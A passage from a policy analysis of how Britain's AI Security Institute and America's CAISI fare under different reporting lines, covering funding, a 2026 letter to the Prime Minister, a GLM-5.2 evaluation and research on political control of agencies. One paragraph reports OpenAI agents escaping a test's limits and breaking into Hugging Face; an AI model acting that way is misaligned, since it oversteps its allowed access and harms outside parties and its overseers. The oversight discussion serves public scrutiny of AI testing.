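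A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". But the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra at the start of September, the same week Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Either the Americans had finished with Astra first, or they applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so the institute's problem was not a lack of contact between leaders. The White House reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan.

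A minister who attends Cabinet and works from the Prime Minister's office probably has a better chance of being heard in Washington than one of the lowest rank. But the Americans had said from the start that they wanted to withhold the models from Britain only until they had tested them. The institute might have regained access once they were satisfied, whoever its minister was.

The delay mattered for the institute's work even though it was short. A tester who receives a model five weeks after launch can still study it, but can't help the developer fix a weakness before customers start using it. The institute also lost a chance to compare its results with the American centre's while the findings could still affect the launch.

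### The letter of 29 November

On Sunday 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote Burnham a four-page warning, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). It is the clearest case so far of the institute's advice reaching the head of government. Burnham read parts of it the next day to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and No 10 published it that afternoon.

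The directors argued that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. They said it is very uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could eventually build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

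Burnham kept the directors' caution when he read out their conclusion, but he added emphasis. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by the committee member Liam Byrne, Burnham himself added that the prospect of recursive self-improvement has "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute. Burnham's warning in No 10's press release went further, describing a "dangerous tipping point". Within a day, the public presentation of a technical judgement had become more dramatic, although nobody had hidden the original.

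Burnham announced several decisions at the same time, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. He proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. The institute would publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami, and Britain would offer its expertise to other countries.

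The letter does not explain all of this, because No 10 is unlikely to have designed a Cabinet committee and an international agreement in a single Sunday night. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter arrived. He also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. As Byrne pointed out, Burnham's principles resembled recommendations that Byrne's own committee had published a fortnight earlier.

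The letter probably did more to justify the announcement than to cause it, but that is still a kind of influence. A prime minister can warn the public about AI with more authority if a body of scientists has put the warning in writing, and MPs can now ask him what he has done about it. Burnham told the committee that Sunak deserved credit for creating the institute, which he called "a global asset".

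However, it was Burnham who decided to publish the letter. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked the institute to do so. If he had disagreed with it or wanted to wait until after the G20, it is not clear that the directors could have published it themselves. The institute can publish technical findings that reflect badly on itself, as it did in its August report on the cyber evaluation, but that doesn't show whether it could publish advice that embarrassed the Prime Minister.

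### Criticisms and replies

Critics have complained from early on that the institute depends on companies' permission. One critic of the Sunak government's plans, quoted by PoliticsHome, called its approach "reliant on the goodwill of AI companies" and warned that a law would take a year or longer to pass. Delay could therefore leave Britain powerless if a company stopped cooperating. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an accident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about safety.

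The events of 2026 supported the critics' view on access, although they had expected companies to withdraw their goodwill, and in September the pressure came from the American government. A British law might require Anthropic to submit a model, but the White House could still withhold approval. The MPs acknowledged that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction.

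Disclosure is a separate problem. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what companies had to report about such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Testing a model before launch would not necessarily have helped, since this accident happened during the developer's own tests.

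The government usually replies that the institute is not meant to be a regulator. Lloyd of Effra told Parliament in 2025 that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, under laws such as those on data protection and equality. Voluntary testing also has advantages: companies may show more to researchers who can't fine them, and the institute built its record without legal powers. But voluntary testing works best when a company has something to gain from it, so it is least dependable for the model a company is most anxious to release.

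A more pointed complaint is that the institute did not prevent Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing sexualised images. It had no power to do so, and a regulator was better placed to act once the images appeared. But Kyle had named child sexual abuse among the crimes on which the institute would focus, so it is fair to ask whether it tested for this kind of misuse and whom it warned. Still, the public could already see that the images existed, and more testing would not have given anyone the authority to stop them quickly.

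The July 2026 move raised another worry, that ministers who promote AI will not want to hear warnings about it. The institute now shares an office, and probably a minister, with the taskforce that promotes AI. Even Burnham's new Cabinet committee is meant both to pursue AI's opportunities and to manage its dangers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew.

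The institute's minister already had this conflict of motives before the move. When Kyle changed the institute's name in 2025, he presented the change as a way to help "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the science department was also responsible for attracting AI companies to Britain. The letter of 29 November is also evidence against the worry, since Burnham gave its warning more publicity than any of the institute's earlier findings had received.

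But the letter suited him, because he wanted an international agreement on AI and the directors gave him reasons for one. A harder case would arise if the institute found that the taskforce should not put a particular model into hospitals or benefit offices, just as ministers were about to announce the contract. The institute would then be objecting to its own minister's project. No such dispute has become public since July, but outsiders cannot know whether one has taken place.

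### What else changed

The reporting line was never the only thing that changed from one period to the next.

| Period | Reporting line | Other possible reasons for the results |
|---|---|---|
| June to November 2023 | Chair to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary | A summit deadline; new recruits and partners |
| November 2023 to July 2026 | Science department, under a junior minister by October 2025 | Promises of access made in 2023; a growing reputation; a change of government |
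| Since July 2026 | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | More capable models; American restrictions; more AI-assisted cyberattacks; the coming G20 presidency |

The speed of hiring in 2023 can't be credited to the Prime Minister alone. When Hogarth published his first report, the summit was eight weeks away, and such a public deadline would have made any department work faster. Growth slowed afterwards partly because it is much harder to triple a large team than a tiny one.

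The institute's loss of access in September 2026 is also weak evidence about the effect of reporting to the Prime Minister. The companies cooperated when the institute was under a junior minister and stopped after it moved to No 10, but the move did not cause this. The White House would have had the same reasons to make its request if the institute had still belonged to the science department.

The move more plausibly explains how quickly the November letter reached Parliament. The directors wrote to the Prime Minister on a Sunday, and he quoted them in Parliament on Monday. Under the old arrangement, they would normally have gone through a junior minister and the Technology Secretary, either of whom could have softened the letter or held it back. But a prime minister with a hearing the next day and a speech to make about AI might have asked for a letter directly, even under the old arrangement.

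Narayan's career makes the comparison harder still. He oversaw the institute as a junior minister in 2025, and a year later he lobbied the White House on its behalf with a seat in Cabinet. His success in October could be partly due to his knowledge of the institute, his higher rank, or a decision the American government had already made to change its position.

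## How has the American body fared with little money and a line to the White House?

The American centre has had far less money than the British institute. In 2026, according to news reports, White House officials forced out its director and told the centre to stop publishing its test results. Both events happened months before the first reports that its staff would answer to the White House, so the new reporting line did not cause either. The centre kept testing models throughout, and its published work is good.

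### What the centre did inside NIST

The centre signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. That autumn it joined the British institute in testing OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two bodies published joint reports, so outsiders could read how they had tested the newest American models.

The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated the earlier ones to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This total can't be compared with the British institute's count of systems, because one model may go through several evaluations.

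Developers often give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This access is valuable because, if safeguards block questions about nerve agents, testers can't find out how much an attacker could learn from the model by getting past them.

The centre makes up for its small size partly by borrowing experts. It runs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group, which brings together specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. The group began under President Biden and was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Through it, the centre can consult people who understand weapons and secret threats without hiring them.

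The best recent indication of the centre's size comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 Transformer article that favours a stronger centre. The article reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. It also described the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

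Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal technology. By that figure, the British institute had almost six times as much. The Associated Press's ratio of eight to one appears to leave out the loan. A two-year loan can pay for computing, but it's a poor way to fund permanent staff.

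### One evaluation: the Chinese model GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the centre didn't need Z.ai's permission to test it. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the model, ran it on its own cloud servers and finished on 8 July, about three weeks after the release.

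The team first checked its set-up by reproducing two of the scores that Z.ai had published. It did this because it was using a compressed version of GLM-5.2, apparently the same one that Z.ai offers its customers, and compression can make a model less capable.

It then compared GLM-5.2 with other models on nine benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of available markers that the model reaches, out of a set of 16 that range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

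| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attacking a browser engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Solving hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
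| GPQA Diamond | Answering graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored less than six points behind GPT-5.5 on one software benchmark, SWE-Bench Verified, but 36 points behind on the other, PortBench. SWE-Bench Verified is public, so models may have seen its problems during training, whereas the centre wrote PortBench itself and keeps it private. PortBench may also be harder, which would spread the scores out.

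Z.ai rated its model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the centre found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Governments created these bodies to make this kind of check on developers' claims.

To combine the results, the team used item response theory, a statistical method long used in school examinations. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. On the centre's scale, if one model is *d* points above another, its odds of solving a task are 10^(*d*/400) times as high. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it would have odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

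By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The team also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

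The assessment acknowledges two limits. Its biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results also show only how easy the model is to misuse by prompting alone, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Three weeks is quick for all this, given that the earlier worked example allowed six weeks for a single test. The centre saved time by reusing automated benchmarks, many of them built by others. It did not run anything like the British institute's uplift studies, so the assessment can't show how much GLM-5.2 would help a novice carry out an attack.

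The GLM-5.2 assessment is better evidence of the centre's competence than of its independence. The centre had already published evaluations of models from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, in September 2025 and May 2026. A finding that Chinese models lag behind American ones is welcome in Washington. Reporting that an American company was about to release a dangerous model would be a much harder test of whether the centre can publish what it finds.

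### Two directors in four months

In January, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In November, the centre's annual allocation was still $10 million.

In April the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days after he started. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, and The Hill gave a similar account, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). Earlier that year, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for every lawful purpose.

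Burns would have overseen tests of models from Anthropic, his former employer, and from its competitors, which was a legitimate reason for concern. But the government presumably knew where he had worked when it hired him, and it could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. The dispute between Anthropic and the administration more likely explains such a sudden dismissal.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. The centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI within weeks of his appointment. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

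Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation. There is no sign that it cancelled the agreements, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that its testing was continuing as before.

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. The department gave no reason, but an official said the appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by 8 November.

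### Outside the main decisions

Fall's centre had little say in the most important American decisions about frontier models that summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reported that the centre seemed to have tested one of the Anthropic models only days before the model went offline, and that Fall had received a briefing on its abilities. But the decision came out of a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and others with access to the president, and the centre's evaluations seemed to have little influence on it.

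The administration also gave similar work to other agencies. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some officials thought this duplicated the centre's existing work. In July, the White House did not name the centre among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities.

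The NSA has far more experience with cyberattacks than NIST and is used to handling secrets, so there was a good reason to involve it. If the aim was to give the work to agencies with more capacity, the choice of CISA is harder to explain. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

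### Why did the centre stop publishing?

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the pause would last while the government carried out the new executive order. The pause came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

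White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not explain the decision in her statement to the newspaper. She called Trump's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" to which numerous agencies contributed.

Secrecy is sometimes justified, as it is for some of the British institute's results, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network might help a criminal. ABC News compared AI testing with car safety, where the government crashes cars and publishes the results, but nobody can use those results to attack other drivers.

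However, the centre could leave out the dangerous details and still publish its general conclusions. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar request in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role in testing but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on it (Budd, 2026). He also noted that the executive order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers. A company might therefore have to wait to learn about a weakness in its own model.

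The halt was only partial. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Wall Street Journal's report, and posted a summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The full document even included cyber scores for Mythos Preview, which belongs to the family of models that had helped cause the alarm.

The instruction may have covered only unreleased or American models, or officials may have made an exception for a report that showed American companies in the lead. Either way, the public would still hear about weaknesses in Chinese models but not in American ones. The July report did not mark a return to normal, since it was still the latest news item on NIST's page for the centre on 24 November.

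By August more members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. At the end of that month, NPR found that the Commerce Department had cut a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy (Wang, 2026, *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*). The change followed a dispute over the Census Bureau, another part of the department, and came too late to explain the June halt. But the policy covers the whole department, so the centre's staff may now find it harder to object if an official asks them to change a finding.

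### The line to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported the plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters, a White House official told the site that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

The Associated Press's 8 November account of an informal line to the White House does not specify which office is involved. It relies on two former government officials who knew about the discussions and asked not to be named, to protect current staff from repercussions. The October report, which also relied on unnamed officials, makes their account more believable. But that report described a plan to move three people, and neither report shows whose instructions the rest of the staff now follow.

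The order of events matters for judging what the new line has done.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The White House removes Burns |
| About April | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invites Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre |
| By 9 June | Cairncross and other officials tell the centre to stop publishing reports |
| 17 July | NIST releases the GLM-5.2 assessment |
| 20 July | Fall resigns |
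| 12 October | First report of the plan for three officials to report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| 8 November | Associated Press reports an informal line to the White House |

The centre stopped publishing at least four months before anyone reported the plan to change whom its staff answered to, so the reporting line described in November can't have caused the halt. The White House may still have caused it, because Lutnick invited Cairncross to help manage the centre about two months before Cairncross helped stop its reports. The centre's formal place inside NIST prevented neither the halt nor the removal of its director.

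Critics of the new arrangement fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. None of the reports gives an example of a White House official changing a result. But Cairncross, one of the two people the centre's senior staff would now answer to, has already helped to withhold a report, which also keeps a finding from the public.

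Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. Their case is reasonable because the centre was left out of White House decisions in the summer. If its leaders had worked alongside Kratsios and Cairncross, they might have had a better chance to explain what Mythos could do before officials chose how to respond. Kratsios had also called for more resources in January, but by November this had not led to a bigger allocation.

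Both sides could be right, because the centre might have more influence over decisions inside the White House while telling the public less. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks. It also promised continued American leadership "for the benefit of the American people".

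### Money or politics?

Some of the centre's problems would probably have been smaller with a larger budget, while others had little to do with money.

| Problem | Likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer staff than the British institute | Lack of money | Its funding is about a sixth to an eighth as large |
| Burns's dismissal | Political direction | The White House reportedly objected to his ties to Anthropic |
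| The halt to public reports | Political direction | The centre could still produce a detailed assessment in July |
| Little influence on the Mythos decision | Mostly political direction | It had tested a model, but other people's views counted for more |
| No permanent director since July | Unclear | Fall's appointment was temporary, and the department has not explained the delay |
| Staff departures | Unclear | Low pay, the uncertainty or better offers could all be reasons |

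The effect of money on the centre's findings is harder to judge. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, they published documents describing how they had tested the models. Transformer found that these documents listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none by the American centre. We would expect the centre to find fewer vulnerabilities with a third of the institute's staff, and this may be the clearest sign that its small budget limits what it finds.

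But lack of money may not be the whole explanation. The companies' documents show only what the companies chose to credit, so the centre could have found weaknesses that it reported privately or in classified work. It may also have spent more time measuring what the models could do than attacking their safeguards.

Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a bill to put the centre into law, thinks it has too many responsibilities for even $20 million a year. He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and admitted that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). More money would let the centre test more models and hire people to look for weaknesses in their safeguards, but it would not have stopped Cairncross and his colleagues from telling the centre to keep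 the results private.

Political direction can also worsen the staff shortage. Researchers who could earn more at an AI company may be less willing to join the centre if the White House can dismiss a director after four days, or if they can't publish what they find.

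## What does reporting to a head of government give, and what does it cost?

Reporting to a head of government helps a testing body mostly because AI companies want contracts, data centre sites and sympathetic rules from that office, and departments want money and political support. A research team of a hundred can offer them very little, so they are more likely to agree to its requests when a refusal might annoy a prime minister or president. The drawbacks are that the body depends on one politician's interest, and that politician's staff gain influence over what it tells everyone else.

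### How a head of government can help

A developer that helps the testers gives up engineers' time and may face an awkward finding just before a launch. But it could lose far more by refusing a prime minister who is about to decide on its data centre than by refusing a junior official. A prime minister can't intervene every time a model arrives late, so this pressure works best for getting a first agreement, as in Britain in 2023.

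Other departments can be as hard to persuade as companies. A testing body may need a toxicologist from the defence ministry, which gains nothing by lending one. The head of government can settle the loan in a single meeting, because ministers owe their jobs to the head of government. A more independent body may have to bargain with the ministry.

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) uses Harry Truman's experience to show that protecting agencies from a president also makes them harder to coordinate. As a senator in the 1930s, Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate America's waterways, so that transport would be "no political football". As president, he found that transport policy was incoherent because it was scattered among agencies he couldn't direct, and he came to support a single department.

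Leaders can also speed up exceptions to the rules on hiring and spending. Those rules guard against favouritism and waste, so an official who waives one risks blame. The risk is smaller if the prime minister asked for the waiver. But a department can obtain exceptions too, as one did for the British institute's pay allowances.

A direct line also means fewer people can stop a warning on its way up. Suppose a junior minister passes on 70% of the warnings he receives, and the cabinet minister above him passes on 70% of those. Only 49% reach the prime minister (0.7 × 0.7). These percentages are invented, but the losses multiply whatever the figures are. A body that can write straight to the prime minister, as the British institute did in November 2026, bypasses both ministers. The prime minister's own staff still decide what goes into the evening's reading, so they may hold back even a warning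 sent directly.

### What the help costs

A head of government has many other problems to deal with. When their attention shifts, the testing body still formally reports to them but loses much of the benefit. Companies notice that nobody senior has called, and departments return to their own priorities. A minister who covers only a few subjects is more likely to notice that a laboratory has had no director for four months.

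The taskforce may also close when the leader it reports to leaves office. If that leader created and defended it, a successor may see it as the previous leader's project. Closing it is easy if no statute protects it and few legislators support it. Even a successor from the same party may want a fresh start.

Staff around a head of government spend much of their time preventing embarrassment. They might ask a testing body for milder wording, a later publication date or a private briefing instead of a report. Often they won't need to ask, because researchers who have seen a colleague's report shelved may write the next one more cautiously. People can also learn this caution from what happens at another agency. *A Government in Chaos*, from the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the civil service, notes that President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor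 Statistics after an unwelcome jobs report.

Finally, the same office usually wants the AI industry to grow. In Britain, some of the same people now work on both growth and safety. Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 safety taskforce, leads the new one that promotes AI, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung is both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to that taskforce. The Cabinet Office and the business department jointly published the AI minister's October speech on safety, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

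An adviser who knows what the institute has found can warn the taskforce before it chooses a product, which is better than objecting afterwards. But an adviser who thinks the product is unsafe will be criticising a programme they help to run.

### What "no warning" means when officials filter the findings

Filtering bad news also makes good news less believable. Suppose a body with perfect tests checks 100 models, finds that 20 are dangerous, and writes a warning for each. If it publishes all 20 warnings, the public can trust that the other 80 models are safe.

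If the head of government's office blocks half of the warnings, the public sees ten. Of the 90 models without a public warning, 80 are safe and ten are dangerous, so the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 10/90, or about 11%. If the office blocks every warning, the public sees 100 models without a warning, and the chance that any one of them is dangerous is 20%, the same as before testing.

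If a share *p* of models is dangerous and the office blocks a share *b* of the warnings, a model with no warning has a *pb* / (1 − *p*(1 − *b*)) chance of being dangerous.

| Share of warnings blocked | Warnings the public sees | Chance that a model without a warning is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0% |
| 10% | 18 | 2.4% |
| 25% | 15 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 10 | 11.1% |
| 75% | 5 | 15.8% |
| All | 0 | 20% |

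People who don't know about the filter are worse off than the table suggests, because they will treat the 11% as zero. A hospital might buy one of the ten dangerous models because it saw no warning.

Suspicion that the office blocks warnings does similar damage even when it blocks none. Suppose an outsider thinks the office is equally likely to block every warning or none. If a single model gets no warning, the outsider should also put the chance that it is dangerous at 11%. An honest government therefore loses much of the value of its tests if outsiders can't check that it is honest.

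A government that wants the public to be able to trust an absence of warnings can gain more by removing the filter than by paying for perfect tests. If the tests miss four of the 20 dangerous models and the office blocks no warnings, the public sees 16 warnings, and four of the other 84 models, or 4.8%, are dangerous. That share is less than half of what it would be with perfect tests and a filter that blocks half the warnings.

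A duty to publish would change the result if it covered every test, including those that find nothing wrong. If officials still withheld ten reports, the public would see 80 clean reports, ten warnings and ten models with no report. Anyone could work out that those ten models were dangerous. To hide the danger, officials would have to get the testers to sign false reports, which is much harder than withholding real ones.

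In practice, some clean reports would also be late. If ten were, 20 models would have no report and half of those models would be dangerous, so a missing report would still be a strong reason for caution. The duty would have to include a list of the models tested and a deadline for each report, because otherwise nobody could tell that one was missing. The reports could still leave out dangerous details.

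If the body reports directly to the head of government and the office filters only what the body publishes, the leader still sees all 20 warnings. The American halt to publication in June 2026 may have had this effect.

### Do political appointees manage worse?

These mechanisms are plausible, but the research on them is uneven. Access to companies is hard to study because neither companies nor governments publish a record of who asked for what. Researchers know more about how political control affects management. In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) used the scores that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to 614 federal programmes. The office scored each programme from 0 to 100, using 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half.

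Lewis then looked up who ran the bureau behind each programme. Of the 242 bureau chiefs whose appointment status he had, about a quarter were career civil servants and most of the rest were political appointees.

| | Career civil servants | Appointees confirmed by the Senate | Other appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total score | 69.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Average score for results | 56.1 | 47.4 | 39.1 |
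| Average months as bureau chief | 38 | 20 | 17 |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 25% | 37% |
| Had worked in the White House | 0% | 8% | 11% |

Appointees tend to run larger and more expensive programmes, which could explain their lower scores. After Lewis allowed for programme type, size and the politics of each programme's creation, the gap was a modest 5 to 6 points, about enough to lift a programme from the 90th percentile to the 95th. Programmes whose chiefs served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, so some protection from the president seems to go with better management.

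Experience explains part of the gap. Chiefs who had already worked in their bureau scored about 4 to 6 points higher, and ten more months in the job was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points. By that standard, the American centre's last two directors, who served four days and three months, had too little time to become good at the job.

Former White House staff scored about 14 points higher on whether a programme had a clear purpose and a sound design, but no higher on results. Someone close to the leader may therefore be good at winning approval for a testing body's remit without being any better at running the tests.

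One weakness is that the scores came from the president's own budget office. But if that office was biased, it probably favoured the president's appointees, so the true gap would be larger. The comparison is also between kinds of manager, not reporting lines. Lewis's *Web Appendix for "Testing Pendleton's Premise"* (2011) adds a scale of distance from the president, running from bodies inside the president's own office to independent commissions, and the main result still holds.

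A later study by Nick Gallo and Lewis, described in The Monkey Cage's *Presidential patronage makes for bad managers* (2013), covered 1,016 programmes and found that appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than both other appointees and career officials. This is less worrying for a body like the 2023 taskforce, because its chair, Hogarth, knew the AI industry and was not appointed as a reward for campaigning.

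Economic forecasters are a closer match for AI testers, because they are experts whose bosses would like good news. Lewis cites research by George Krause and Kevin Corder, who found that the president's budget office was more optimistic in some long-range forecasts than the less political Social Security Administration. But neither agency became more optimistic as its staff became more political, so something other than political staffing may explain the difference.

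Krause, Lewis and James Douglas also studied revenue forecasts in the American states. The most accurate came from mixed offices, where either a political appointee led career staff or a career director led staff without job protection. The 2023 taskforce had a similar mix, with Hogarth as chair and Ilott, a civil servant, as director.

### How much freedom should experts have?

Fukuyama (2013) argues in *What Is Governance?* that a government's quality depends on its capacity, meaning its resources and the professionalism of its staff, and on how much autonomy its officials have. Officials with too little autonomy have to follow detailed orders that may not fit the case in front of them, while officials with too much start to choose their own goals. The best level is in between, and it rises with capacity because skilled officials make better use of their freedom. Fukuyama uses this to explain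 why advisers tell poor countries to limit their officials' discretion while rich countries try to give theirs more.

Fukuyama's argument connects a testing body's budget to its reporting line. A government that hires excellent researchers and then tells them which tests to run wastes much of what it paid for. A weak, under-funded team might benefit from closer direction, at least about which risks to study first. But his argument is about how officials carry out policy. It doesn't give a minister a reason to edit a weak team's findings, since rewriting the conclusions wouldn't make the tests more accurate.

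Rasul and Rogger (2018), in *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, compared independent engineers' assessments of how far 4,700 Nigerian public projects had progressed with surveys of how the civil service organisations responsible managed their staff. Organisations completed more of their projects when they gave officials more autonomy, and fewer when they relied more on incentives and monitoring. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 63 organisations, one standard deviation more autonomy, roughly the step from an average organisation to one in the top sixth, went with an 18% higher completion rate.

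The study shows only a correlation, which may arise because better organisations trust their staff more. *Managing bureaucrats* also explains that the projects were mostly things like roads and buildings. It is harder to check whether a tester looked hard enough for a hidden danger than whether a road is finished. Both autonomy and political interference are therefore riskier in AI testing, because a lazy team or a meddling politician would be harder to catch.

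Political control may affect who applies to work at an agency. Bednar (2025) argues in the *Stanford Law Review* that agencies may struggle to hire experienced experts as the president gains more control over them, and that presidents who push control too far can end up less able to carry out their own policies. The hiring problem could be worse at an AI testing body than at most agencies, because AI researchers have well-paid alternatives.

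The recent spread of political appointees through US agencies is something like a large trial of political control. The Partnership for Public Service's *Precedent abandoned* counts 16 agencies and parts of agencies that from 2009 to 2024 had no political appointees who don't need Senate confirmation, but had at least one by March 2026. The group's *Expertise replaced* reports that science agencies have gained such appointees too, with the National Institutes of Health going from none for most of 2009 to 2021 to seven, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from one to 12. The group blames the appointees for political scrutiny of research grants and says spending on new medical research has fallen about $1 billion behind earlier years. Other factors, such as staff cuts, may also have contributed to the delay.

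### Do protected bodies last longer?

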